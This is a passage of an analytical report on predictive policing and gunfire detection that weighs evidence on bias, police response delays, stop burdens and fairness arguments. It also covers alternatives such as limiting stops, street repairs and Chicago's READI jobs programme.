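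The inspectors compared the race of people on the active list with that of people arrested for violent crime. Black people made up similar shares of each, at 31% of the list and 34% of those arrested. This is a reasonable check on whether officers chose names unfairly from among those arrested, but it can't reveal bias in the arrests themselves. It also doesn't show how much police contact the programme added for residents of any neighbourhood.

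The police ended LASER after the audit. A spokesman said the data were inconsistent, according to Government Technology. The audit therefore helped to end the programme without establishing whether it had done more harm than good.

### Forecasts and stop rates in Britain

Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* counted 33 police forces using prediction tools, concluded that the tools breach human rights law, and called for a ban. Amnesty also published a map showing which tool each force uses, its stop and search rate, and the make-up of the local population.

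The map shows forecasts and police contact, but not the patrols that might connect them. A force that makes many searches may have made just as many before it bought the software. A more informative audit would compare a force's searches before and after it adopted a tool, or compare searches on streets the tool selected with searches on streets it did not.

Still, stop rates matter because they measure what residents experience. Singh (2025) reports in *Policing should not serve to divide us* that police made 24.5 stops and searches for every 1,000 Black people in the year to March 2023. The rate for white people was about a quarter of that, according to official figures. These figures are national, so they describe British policing in general rather than the effect of prediction tools.

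The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces put resources where people report the most crime, and that visible patrols in hotspots deter violence and make residents feel safer. This may well be true, and the field trials give it some support, but it doesn't address the searches in Amnesty's figures.

### Who gets onto Delhi's crime map?

In *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System* (2020), lawyer Vidushi Marda and sociologist Shivangi Narayan studied how Delhi police produce the records behind their crime maps. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that they had hoped to examine datasets, models and outcomes, but realised they had to start with how police created the data (*In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*).

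The maps drew on calls to the emergency number and on formal complaints. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan reports that call takers said people in "posh areas" did not call, while people in poor areas called all the time. The call takers also classified each call by type of crime. They used an address database that worked badly for informal settlements, where many homes have no standard address. Marda adds that police took calls from poorer people less seriously.

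These problems distort the map in different directions. Frequent calls from a settlement add crimes to the map, but a call taker who dismisses a caller or can't find the address leaves a crime off. Marda and Narayan's evidence shows how errors arise, but it can't show whether poor settlements end up with too many patrols or too few.

Narayan also saw that an accurate map does not always change whom the police suspect. One officer blamed crime on what he called "Muslim areas". When she pointed out that his own maps showed almost no crime there, he answered that the residents went out to steal in richer districts, though the maps gave him no reason to suspect them.

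*Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction* (Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary, 2026) describes a newer project with the Delhi police to forecast snatchings and robberies. The project used emergency calls because fewer than 15% of calls about street crime become formal complaints. The call data should include many victims whom the complaints leave out, though not those whose calls the police dismissed.

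Sriram and colleagues also found that some of the markets, temples and metro stations that police considered risky were not. A forecast can therefore correct police assumptions if officers accept it. But the researchers judge their model by how well it predicts street crime, and a model can predict crime well however many people officers stop at a hotspot.

### Who waits while police answer an alert?

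Sending an officer to one place keeps her from being somewhere else. The best evidence on this effect comes from ShotSpotter, a SoundThinking product that uses microphones to detect gunfire. It sends officers to places that software selects, although it doesn't forecast crime. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) reports that this happened about 70 times a day in Chicago. If each alert occupied two officers for 20 minutes, that would take up about 47 hours of police time a day.

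Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of them and a stop after about 2%. The inspectors also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search people there, so the alerts could lead officers to regard the neighbourhood itself as suspicious.

New York City's comptroller, who audits city agencies, reported in 2024 that police had confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of gunshot alerts in the months sampled. In June 2023, officers spent about 427 hours on alerts they could not confirm.

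SoundThinking responds to such figures by arguing that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false, because a gunman can leave without anyone finding a bullet casing or a witness. This is a fair point about accuracy, but answering an alert takes officers' time even if the shot was real, so an accurate detector can still delay the response to other calls.

Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how much ShotSpotter delayed police responses to 911 calls in Chicago. Police districts got the system at different times, so they could compare changes in districts that had it with changes in districts that did not yet have it. After it arrived, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to 911 calls, and officers reached the scene 13% later. Officers also became less likely to make an arrest. Vogel (2024), in *Will Chicago Learn From Its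 Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?*, gives the delays as one minute to dispatch and nearly two minutes to arrive.

The people who waited longer lived in the districts that ShotSpotter was supposed to protect. An audit of the alerts alone would have missed the longer waits, because they appear in the records of other calls.

### What ShotSpotter's supporters count

ShotSpotter also has benefits. In WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024), council members from the city's South and West Sides argued that without the system, police would never have known about some shootings, because nobody had called 911. In such cases, an alert could greatly help anyone who was wounded.

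An evaluation in Chicago and Kansas City found that police with ShotSpotter responded faster to gunfire and took no more enforcement action than after 911 calls, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice. Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) says that the system helped police find victims and evidence but did not lead to the promised arrests, convictions or fall in gun violence.

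Estimates of how much time gunfire alerts save depend on how arrivals are recorded. Chicago police figures showed officers reaching alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls about gunfire. According to South Side Weekly, those figures came from arrival times that officers logged themselves, and a study using GPS data from patrol cars found a difference of only about ten seconds. The GPS figure is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on when an officer remembers to log an arrival.

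Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that police response times for the most urgent calls had since fallen by 4.2 minutes in areas that used to have sensors, about twice as much as elsewhere.

In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking objects that sociologist Robert Vargas's analysis was not peer reviewed, had no published method and did not account for the seasons. The company also thinks the analysis should have included only calls about shots fired, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). Vargas says he did not mean to establish cause and effect.

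The company is right that a headline figure of 4.2 minutes is misleading, since waits also fell by about half that much in places without sensors. The remaining two minutes or so is close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the system was introduced, which makes both results more believable. Areas with sensors may, however, have improved more because they had the longest waits to begin with. But looking only at calls about gunfire would exclude the people most likely to have waited longer, such as someone reporting a break-in.

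Forecasts probably delay the police response to other callers less when officers visit the boxes between calls, as they did in Los Angeles, than when cars are assigned to the boxes full-time, as in the Philadelphia trial. The audits of forecasting in Los Angeles and the other PredPol cities did not measure how long other callers waited.

### Passing one audit and failing another

An audit's result can depend heavily on the link the auditor chooses, as an invented city illustrates. It has a poor neighbourhood, Riverside, and a well-off one, Hillside, each with 10,000 residents. A survey of victims finds three times as much burglary and car theft in Riverside as in Hillside. Officers visit a box once each time it is on the list, and they stop only local residents.

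| In one year | Riverside | Hillside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries and car thefts | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Times a box is on the list | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Listings per crime | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of visits that include a stop | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Stops | 600 | 80 | 7.5 |
| Stops per 1,000 residents | 60 | 8 | 7.5 |

An auditor of forecasts would approve this system. It lists boxes in exact proportion to crime, and the survey shows that police records have not distorted the list. Suppose also that the forecasts are equally accurate, with a crime occurring in one listed box in a hundred in each neighbourhood. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* describes critics who think such checks are the wrong test when the data reflect an unjust society. Here the checks miss something more basic, because they don't cover what officers do after they arrive.

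An auditor who measured police contact would find that a Riverside resident is 7.5 times as likely to be stopped. If the city required that stops per resident differ by no more than crime does, the system would fail, because crime differs only by a factor of three. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from what officers do on arrival. Riverside's cars may be older and have more broken lights, or officers may be more suspicious there.

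If the visits prevent three crimes per 1,000 listings, close to Jabri's estimate, they prevent 18 crimes in Riverside and 6 in Hillside. But Riverside's residents go through 33 stops for each crime prevented, compared with 13 in Hillside.

Moving boxes to Hillside would narrow the gap in stops but leave more of Riverside's crime without a patrol. If officers instead made stops on 4% of visits in both places, Riverside would keep all its patrols, its stops would fall from 600 to 240 a year, and the ratio would fall from 7.5 to 3.

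## Do the benefits to residents justify the burden, and who should decide?

In the invented city, police stopped 33 people in Riverside for each burglary or car theft they prevented. A resident whose car has just been stolen may think that worthwhile, while a neighbour whom police have stopped four times this year may not. Even with the same audit figures, they may disagree about whether the patrols are worthwhile and who should decide.

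### The case for more patrols where there are more victims

In 2015, 52% of American homicide victims whose race the FBI recorded were Black, although Black people made up 13% of the population. Risse and Zeckhauser argue that it is fair to burden one group more than others if that group gains more from the policy than it loses. They were writing about racial profiling, but the argument suits patrols better, because a patrol mostly protects the street it is on. The people who see the most officers therefore also get most of the protection.

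Spreading patrols evenly would give people in high-crime areas less protection relative to their risk. Suppose two streets each get one police visit a day, but one has five times as many robberies. Residents of that street get a fifth as many visits per robbery, and if they are poor, they are less able to move away or pay for an alarm. If the city ignored a reliable forecast for fear of over-policing them, some would be robbed when patrols could have prevented it.

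Withdrawing police can also do harm. Chicago had 54% more homicides in 2016 than in 2015, and most of the increase came in a few poor, largely Black neighbourhoods. Manski and Nagin (2017), in *Assessing benefits, costs, and disparate racial impacts of confrontational proactive policing*, describe two competing explanations. One is that gangs were retaliating against each other, and the other is that police pulled back from these neighbourhoods after protests over a video of an officer killing Laquan McDonald. If the second is right, the withdrawal did residents serious harm.

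But when New York gave up mass stops, serious crime did not rise more in the neighbourhoods most affected than elsewhere. The risk of under-protection is therefore a good reason to keep officers on dangerous streets, but a much weaker reason to have them stop people there.

### How much policing do residents want, and what kind?

Most Black Americans don't want police to spend less time in their area, but most haven't asked for the extra patrols that a forecast might bring. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 61% wanted police to spend as much time there as they already did, 20% wanted more and 19% wanted less.

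People are much less happy with how police behave. In a survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 56% of Black Americans said police tactics were too harsh. The institute's *Policing in America* reports that 77% of Black people and 62% of white people opposed racial profiling in traffic and pedestrian stops. In another survey, which Manski and Nagin cite, about 78% of white people who had been stopped on the street said the police had behaved properly, compared with 38% of Black people.

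These answers are consistent, because a mother can want police on her street without wanting them to search her son. But they come from national surveys that group people by race, so they don't show what residents of poor neighbourhoods want, let alone residents of the streets that the forecasts flag.

### Can an unbiased forecast be unfair?

The philosopher Purves (2022) asks whether forecasting could be unfair even if police use it in good faith and don't abuse anyone. He first considers the common objection that forecasts are biased against Black neighbourhoods, and finds it inconclusive. The objection is strongest against forecasts based on arrests, but PredPol mainly used crimes that victims reported. The owner of a stolen car usually doesn't know who took it, so prejudice about the thief can't affect whether she reports it.

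Purves adds that crime reports may even understate crime in Black neighbourhoods. In a Cato survey, 78% of white Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed, compared with 54% of Black Americans. But in the national figures Singal cites, Black victims reported a slightly larger share of the violent crimes against them than white victims did. What people say they would do as witnesses may differ from what victims do. The conflicting evidence supports Purves's broader point that critics need evidence of bias in the system they are criticising.

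He then argues that even an unbiased system can be unfair. On his view, justice requires police to spread the burdens of law enforcement roughly equally among innocent people of different races, even if an unequal spread would prevent more crime. In heavily patrolled areas, police are more likely to search or arrest innocent people by mistake or, in the worst case, shoot them.

Risse and Zeckhauser would reply that the residents who bear the burden also get the most protection. Purves answers that a benefit can't justify a burden if the people receiving the benefit have reasonably refused it.

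### What does refusing a benefit do?

Purves takes this idea from another philosopher, Jonathan Parry. Suppose an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with one passenger inside. A bystander could save the passenger by shooting the attacker, but the passenger is a committed pacifist and tells the bystander not to. Parry thinks the bystander can't then justify shooting by saying it would benefit the passenger.

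If only four of the five passengers refuse, the bystander may still shoot to save the fifth. But if the shot would also endanger innocent people nearby, he can weigh only the fifth passenger's life against that danger.

Purves treats residents as the passengers and the innocent people police stop as the people nearby. Suppose patrols give each of 100 residents a benefit worth 3 and impose burdens worth 200 on innocent people.

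| Residents who refuse | Benefit that counts | Does it outweigh the burden of 200? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Yes |
| 19 | 243 | Yes |
| 40 | 180 | No |

One resident's refusal is therefore not a veto. It only removes that resident's benefit from the calculation.

A refusal counts only if it is reasonable, which rules out refusing because of an officer's race, for example. Purves thinks many Black Americans have good reasons to refuse. One is that police have often mistreated Black people, so distrust is sensible. Another is that parents have a duty to protect their sons from harm, including harm by police. A third is that people whom society has confined to poor, segregated neighbourhoods, without a fair share of its benefits, may owe it less cooperation. This third reason depends on poverty as well as race, so it might partly apply in poor neighbourhoods where most residents are not Black.

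Purves's rule would be hard to apply. He knew of no survey that asked people whether they consented to crime forecasting, and telling a Gallup poll that you want to see the police less often is not the same as refusing their protection. Small children cannot accept or refuse protection, and it would be odd to ignore the benefit to them because their parents had refused it. It is also unclear what people would be refusing, since the algorithm provides no separate benefit if an analyst with a map would have sent the same patrol.

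### Can a neighbourhood consent for the people police stop?

In the lift example, the passengers can give up their own benefit, but they can't give anyone else's consent to be shot at. Similarly, a grandmother can tell police not to use her safety as a reason to stop young men, or she can welcome the patrols, in which case her benefit counts. But she can't consent for her grandson, and the harm to him still counts even if everyone else on the street supports the patrols.

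Police stop some residents of a neighbourhood more than others. In New York, most of the people stopped were young men, and Manski and Nagin report that 88% of stops there from 2002 to 2013 led to no arrest or summons. In *Evaluating Proactive Police Units*, Goldstein (2017) expects the costs of nearly any proactive policing policy to fall mainly on people who are young, male or non-white. A residents' meeting could approve such a policy even though hardly anyone in the room would ever be stopped, and the youngest people affected would be too young to vote.

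Individual dissenters should not be able to block a patrol either. Democracies impose taxes and speed limits on people who voted against them, and a neighbour who wants protection has a claim too. A majority can reasonably choose how often officers visit, because everyone on the street benefits from their presence and a parked patrol car burdens few people. But the neighbours cannot give up the grandson's claim not to be searched without a good reason, because that claim is his.

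### An equation for the trade-off

Manski and Nagin's model shows what a city would need to know to decide how many people to stop. It covers confrontational tactics such as stopping and frisking pedestrians. For one group of people and one type of crime, the total cost to society is

cost = aρ(1 − t)² + bρ(1 − t)t + c[1 − ρ(1 − t)]t

Here t is the chance that police stop a member of the group, and ρ is the share of the group who would commit the crime if police stopped nobody. The model assumes that stops deter people in a straight line, so the share who offend is ρ(1 − t). It also assumes that a stop always foils the crime if the person is an offender. The three terms are:

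- the cost of successful crimes, at a each
- the cost of catching and punishing offenders, at b each
- the cost of stopping innocent people, at c each

If a − b + c is positive, as Manski and Nagin think it usually is, the cost is lowest when

t = [(2a − b)ρ − c(1 − ρ)] / [2(a − b + c)ρ]

If the result is below zero, police should stop nobody, and if it is above one, they should stop everyone. With invented values of 100 for a and 20 for b, if 5% of the group would offend and the harm of stopping an innocent person is 5, the best stop rate is (9 − 4.75) / 8.5, or 50%. The table shows how much this rate depends on c.

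| Cost of stopping an innocent person (c) | 2% would offend | 5% would offend | 10% would offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stop 50% | Stop 87% | Stop 99% |
| 5 | Stop nobody | Stop 50% | Stop 79% |
| 10 | Stop nobody | Stop nobody | Stop 50% |

In the middle column, police should stop nearly everyone if c is 2 and nobody if c is 10. In 2017, Manski and Nagin knew of no estimate of c. Two people who accept the same model and crime figures could therefore disagree about whether to continue mass stops or end them.

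An accurate forecast would not settle whether the benefits justify the burden, because it predicts offending under existing policing, not ρ, and gives no information about a, b or c. Ponomarenko and Friedman (2017) write in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Public Safety* that the United States spends over $100 billion a year on policing, but that very little is known about whether the benefits of particular practices outweigh the costs.

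The model's high stop rates also depend on its assumption that stops are very effective. Manski and Nagin cite an estimate that New York's 685,000 stops in 2011 reduced crime by only 2%. Suppose stops deterred and foiled only a quarter as much crime as the model assumes. In the middle column, stops would then be worthwhile only if c were below about 2.4, rather than 9.5, so police should stop nobody if c is 5.

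### What would residents give up to avoid police force?

In *The Value of Policing*, Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026) estimate the price people put on a related harm, police use of force. They asked 1,035 American renters to choose between imaginary homes that differed in rent, size, school quality, violent crime and how often police used force nearby. On average, renters would pay $9 more a month for one fewer violent crime per 10,000 residents a year, and $35 more for one fewer use of force. They would therefore accept about four more violent crimes to avoid one use of force.

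The four-to-one ratio did not vary with race or income, and 71% of the renters earned less than $50,000 a year, so it is unlikely to reflect only the views of well-off people with little experience of crime. Some renters treated police force as a sign of a bad area, which could exaggerate their dislike of the force itself. In a smaller follow-up survey, the ratio was still more than three to one after the researchers excluded people who did this.

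Holz and colleagues used the work schedules of Chicago police to estimate how extra officers affect crime and the use of force. An extra tactical officer, who does more high-stakes work than a patrol officer, prevented about 7 violent crimes per 1,000 shifts but added 3 uses of force. If people dislike one use of force as much as four violent crimes, the added force did as much harm as 12 violent crimes, more than the 7 prevented. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the benefit and harm were equal. Extra patrol officers had no detectable effect on crime or force.

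The study shows that a city can ask people to weigh policing against crime, and that including even one of the harms of policing can change whether hiring more officers looks worthwhile. It does not estimate c, because it counts force against guilty people as well as innocent ones and leaves out the millions of stops in which police use no force.

### Ratios and differences

A policy can do the least total harm and still leave some people worse off. In 2011, New York police made about 8 fruitless stops for every 10 Black men aged 18 to 24. Manski and Nagin think many of these men were worse off overall, because those who stayed away from gangs and drug dealing were less likely to become victims but still had to put up with the stops. Older people and white people probably gained.

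Manski and Nagin prefer to measure this inequality by the difference between two groups' stop rates rather than the ratio. In their example, which is close to New York's actual figures, police stopped young Black men once a year on average in 2011 and young white men 0.1 times. By 2015 the averages were 0.03 and 0.003. The ratio was ten to one in both years, but the difference fell from 0.9 extra stops a year for the average young Black man to 0.027.

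Halving all stops across the city would cut the gap between Riverside and Hillside from 52 stops per 1,000 residents to 26, but the ratio would stay at 7.5. The gap is the better measure of the extra burden on residents. The ratio is still useful, because one that stays high may be a sign that officers are treating the two neighbourhoods differently.

### Should police give up forecasting?

Some critics think no version of predictive policing is acceptable. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a general argument against basing decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of what they will do. They tested seven objections against eight such tools, including COMPAS, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that these tools are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that whoever deploys them should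 have to prove the systems are not harmful.

Wang and colleagues object that even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision, because the decision can change the outcome. If you know it will rain, you can decide to take an umbrella without knowing anything else, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. They found no real policy problem this simple. Setting a higher bail, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

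They explicitly exclude PredPol from their definition because it makes decisions about places. Their argument therefore applies to person-based risk lists that use machine learning, though none of the eight tools was a police watch list. Much of their evidence is also partial. Their presumption can be overcome, since they accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm.

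Community groups also oppose forecasts about places. In Britain, Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* (August 2026) states the position of a coalition of digital, racial and migrant justice groups. It calls for an end to predictive policing and objects to the "paternalistic" argument that its public benefits outweigh its harms. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* adds that police data are flawed and that acting against people who have committed no crime undermines the presumption of innocence.

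The coalition's best point against an accurate system is its complaint about paternalism, which is close to Purves's argument. The presumption of innocence is a stronger objection to risk lists than to a patrol that watches a street. The coalition also objects to introducing these tools without the public's consent, which is hard to reconcile with a ban. If consent matters, a neighbourhood that wants a burglary forecast has some claim to one.

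The R Street Institute supports forecasting with conditions and lists it under "adopt with caution". It wants independent evidence that a tool works, audits for bias, and open models that show why a place is dangerous. It prefers combining forecasts with other help to relying on enforcement alone, and thinks taxpayers should not have to fund tools that lack evidence. Like Wang and colleagues, R Street thinks whoever wants to use the tool should have to prove its worth. But none of its conditions requires the consent of the people who live in the areas the forecasts flag.

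### Who gets asked in Britain?

In January 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for a national centre to spread AI through policing (Science & Technology in Policing, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, 2026). The centre opened in June as PoliceAI, with a stated budget of £75 million over three years. *Launch of PoliceAI* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2026) describes this budget as part of a £140 million programme that also pays for 40 more live facial recognition units.

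In August, Open Rights Group was still citing £115 million, and linked the money to tools ranging from office software to crime prediction. But Katz (2026) wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the centre would focus on administrative work such as reviewing CCTV, preparing case files and classifying crimes. The government's knife crime map is a clearer example of official support for forecasting. The administrative tools could still affect forecasts, because software that classifies crimes helps create the records forecasts use.

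Campaigners also disagree about what to ask for. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing, a regulator, a right to challenge decisions, and a ban only on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. PoliceAI plans to publish a register of the AI tools that police use, according to Government Transformation's *Launch of “PoliceAI” centre announced*. Residents could use the register to see which tools their force had chosen, but it would not give them a say in the choice. Open Rights Group's coalition scheduled public meetings in London, Manchester and Bristol for the autumn. Meetings run by opponents of the technology are useful for hearing objections but are a poor guide to what most residents think.

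*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* reports a more balanced attempt, in which 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics spent a day assessing 13 uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias. Small mixed groups rated each use as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All three groups that assessed hotspot forecasting rated it medium, meaning that police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that assessed tools for predicting whether individuals would reoffend rated them unacceptable.

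The participants thus distinguished between places and people in much the same way as Wang and colleagues. They objected to forecasts based on arrest data and did not think more arrests were a worthwhile goal, but they did not object to planning where officers go. They were more interested in using the maps to bring in other services.

The day also showed how hard it is to consult people well. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked technical knowledge, while police who knew just as little about AI seemed to need none. The organisers had recruited mainly through a police programme on racial equality, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. One participant pointed out that young people, whom police are most likely to stop, were missing too.

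The researchers warn that citing their study as proof that communities have been consulted would be a misuse of it. A police force that wanted such proof would have to ask people on the streets identified in its forecasts, including teenagers. It would need to ask about patrols and stops separately, before buying the software, so that it could still decide against the purchase if people objected.

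## Which changes reduce the side effects?

A city can try to reduce the harm by changing the forecast, changing what officers do with it, or deciding whether to use one. The table shows how each change would affect the case in Box A, where an officer stopped a driver for a broken brake light and found his pills.

| Change | What would happen in Box A |
|---|---|
| Leave drug arrests out of the forecast | Police still charge the driver, but the charge does not bring more patrols |
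| Share patrols equally among groups | The box may drop off the list even if its burglary risk is high |
| Limit stops for minor offences | The officer visits the block but lets the driver pass |
| Repair the street | The landlord fits stronger doors and the city adds lights |
| Offer services | An outreach worker offers a job to a young man at risk of being shot |
| Evaluate before buying | The city learns how many stops to expect for each burglary prevented |

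### Leave out what officers discover

Leaving out discovered crimes has little downside if police want to forecast burglary or robbery. But a force that wants to forecast drug dealing would have little data left except residents' calls. It could instead keep its drug records and filter them, as in the urn correction, if it knows how often officers visit each area.

Neither method limits what officers do in a box. The Los Angeles algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, even though its data excluded drug crime.

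### Can the software share patrols equally?

*A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) changed a formula like PredPol's so that it would send similar amounts of patrol to white, Black and Hispanic residents. PredPol did not adopt the method from this Indianapolis study.

In their version, the background rate μ in each box depends on past crime there and on how many people of each group live there. The software adjusts the weights on these numbers to move patrols from one group to another. It measures each group's exposure to patrols as

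p = group members living in the listed boxes on an average day / group members in the whole city

It then adds up the squared differences between every pair of groups:

F = (p₁ − p₂)² + (p₁ − p₃)² + (p₂ − p₃)²

Suppose a city has 60,000 white, 30,000 Black and 10,000 Hispanic residents, of whom 1,200, 1,500 and 600 respectively live in listed boxes. The exposures are 2%, 5% and 6%, so F = 0.03² + 0.04² + 0.01² = 0.0026. If the software moved the boxes until 3.3% of each group lived in one, F would be zero.

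The ordinary method chooses the values that make the past crimes most likely, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood. The new method maximises

log-likelihood − χF

The number χ sets how much accuracy the city will give up for equality. At zero, the software ignores equality. At a very high value, it makes the exposures nearly equal even if the boxes then miss many crimes.

Mohler and colleagues fitted both versions to Indianapolis crimes from 2012 and tested them on those from 2013, choosing 50 boxes a day each for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft.

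| | Ordinary formula | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol per Black resident, compared with white residents | 1.5 to 2.5 times | Nearly equal, or up to 1.35 times for assault and burglary |
| Patrol per Hispanic resident, compared with white residents | 2 to 4 times | Nearly equal, or up to 1.35 times for assault and burglary |
| Crimes in the boxes, for every 20 that the ordinary boxes contain | 20 | About 6 to 15, depending on the crime |

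The loss of accuracy was large, although the new boxes still contained at least six times as many crimes as boxes placed at random. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, describes another method, which limits how unequally a city can share its patrols. In a hypothetical example, the patrolled areas contain 17 crimes instead of 30. Wheeler expects perfect equality to cause a similarly large loss of accuracy in most cities. He thinks a more realistic aim is for police to be able to promise that a new strategy won't worsen existing racial disparities.

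In the simulated Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that systems that treated neighbourhoods more equally also tended to detect more crime, while racial fairness was not correlated with accuracy. However, they compared different systems and did not force any of them to be fair. A city might therefore find a system that is both fairer and more accurate than its current one, but adding a fairness penalty to a system could still make it less accurate.

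### Equal patrols, unequal burdens

The penalty is based on who lives in a box, not on whom officers stop there, so equal patrols can still lead to unequal stops. In the invented city of Riverside and Hillside, suppose police moved 2,000 visits a year from Riverside to Hillside, so that each neighbourhood got 4,000. Officers stop someone on 10% of visits in Riverside and 4% in Hillside, so they would still make 400 stops a year in Riverside and 160 in Hillside. Riverside would also lose a third of its patrols, despite having three times as much crime as Hillside.

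Mohler and colleagues recognise this danger. The penalty can correct the bias if a neighbourhood's records are high because of biased arrests, but it takes protection away from victims if residents really do suffer more crime. The second explanation seems more likely for the crimes they tested, since police mostly learn about those crimes from victims.

A city could also use the method for income groups, because F works for any groups whose addresses the city knows. That would fit the problem of poor neighbourhoods better, but it would have the same drawback.

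### Limit the stops, keep the patrols

Riverside could keep its patrols and have far fewer stops if its officers stopped people as rarely as Hillside's do. Banning stops for minor offences is one way to do this. Since 2022, Philadelphia has barred its police from pulling a driver over just because one brake light is out. Under that rule, police would not have stopped the driver in Box A.

Under a ban, officers will miss some of the guns and wanted people they would otherwise have found. In New York and Seattle, this loss appears to have been small. A ban could still fail if officers find other reasons to stop the same people, or don't record the stops they make.

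*Abolition by Algorithm*, a law review article, proposes using forecasts to decide which stops and patrols to give up. Software would rank them by their likely usefulness, and police would drop the least useful, stopping before the cuts caused crime to rise. The article estimates that police could make between 42% and 88% fewer street stops and still find as much dangerous contraband. It also suggests that police could stop patrolling at least half of city blocks without more people becoming victims.

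These estimates come from evaluations of algorithms, not from cities that tried the policy. The article cites the Los Angeles trial, but police there did not withdraw from half the city. The estimate for stops is more useful, though finding contraband is not the same as preventing crime. People might carry more weapons if they learned police were making far fewer stops.

As with New York's stops, ratios can hide the improvement. In the article's example, a country where 12% of people are Black frees 900,000 of its million prisoners, and the Black share of the remaining prisoners rises from 33% to 40%. But the number of Black prisoners beyond what their 12% share of the population would predict falls from 210,000 to 28,000. Similarly, a ban on minor stops could greatly reduce the total number of stops while increasing the share that happen in poor neighbourhoods.

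### Fix the place

Risk terrain modelling identifies physical features associated with crime, so a city can use it to choose repairs. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), criminologist Nancy La Vigne described a project in Newark, New Jersey, where maps showed gun violence clustering around bodegas (small corner shops). Residents interviewed the owners and customers, and the project then installed lighting. Some kinds of violent crime fell afterwards, but La Vigne gave no comparison with similar places that did not get lights.

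Earlier tests of risk terrain modelling in American cities also reported falls in crime, but they mostly involved sending police to the risky places, so they can't show what repairs alone would do. Randomised trials of repairs are more informative, though they did not use crime forecasts. In New York, extra lighting around public housing cut serious outdoor crime at night by about a third. In Philadelphia, cleaning up and planting vacant lots reduced gun violence by 29% in neighbourhoods below the poverty line.

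Repairs, such as fixing street lights, avoid most of the side effects of patrols because they don't involve searching people. However, they cost money and take too long to respond to a forecast that changes every shift. They suit places like Box B, where the risk has been high for months.

### Offer a job instead of a police visit

In Chicago, a programme called READI looked for men likely to shoot someone or be shot in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods, and offered them jobs and therapy. An algorithm picked some of them by forecasting their risk from police records of arrests and victims. Outreach workers suggested others, and a smaller group came from prisons and the local jail.

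*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the programme with a lottery. About half of the 2,456 men were offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that lead them into trouble. Each week, they could work up to 29.5 hours and attend group therapy on three mornings.

Before the study, 35% of the men had been shot. Those who did not receive an offer suffered 11 shootings or killings per 100 men over the next 20 months, 52 times the city's average rate.

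The programme had no detectable effect on the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance, an average of three kinds of serious violence. Taken separately, the three kinds showed mixed results. The table shows the estimated effects on men who accepted the offer, compared with similar men who received no offer.

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Those suggested by outreach workers |
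|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −65% (may be chance) | −79% |
| Being shot or killed | −12% (may be chance) | −43% (borderline) |
| Arrests for other serious violence | +11% (may be chance) | Small fall (may be chance) |

None of the results for men chosen by the algorithm was statistically significant, but the programme may have helped them too. They were about 40 percentage points less likely to start than men suggested by outreach workers, which made the estimates imprecise. Trust may partly explain this difference in take-up. Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 99 participants for *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence* and found that many had deeply distrusted anyone outside their immediate circle before they joined.

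Men suggested by outreach workers benefited mainly if the algorithm also gave them high scores. This comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that the two methods work better together. An algorithm that predicts who is likely to be shot may not predict who would change his life if offered a job.

READI cost about $52,000 per participant, not counting wages. A hundred participants cost $5.2 million and had 2.2 fewer arrests for shootings and homicides. The benefits can still exceed the cost, because shootings do enormous harm and police never make an arrest for many of them. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the programme saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at least about four times its cost. This result is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on a small number of shootings and on the value the researchers gave each one.

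Some men had to cross rival territory to attend READI, and Bhatt and colleagues report frequent fights and occasional gun violence at the sites. Still, READI looks like a better use of a similar forecast than Chicago's first police risk list, which brought people more police contact without any detectable protection.

Other programmes that rely on outreach workers have also had mixed results. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* describes an evaluation of one in Baltimore that found no lasting fall in neighbourhood shootings. People who finished a Chicago programme were 73% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime, but they may already have been more ready to change than those who dropped out.

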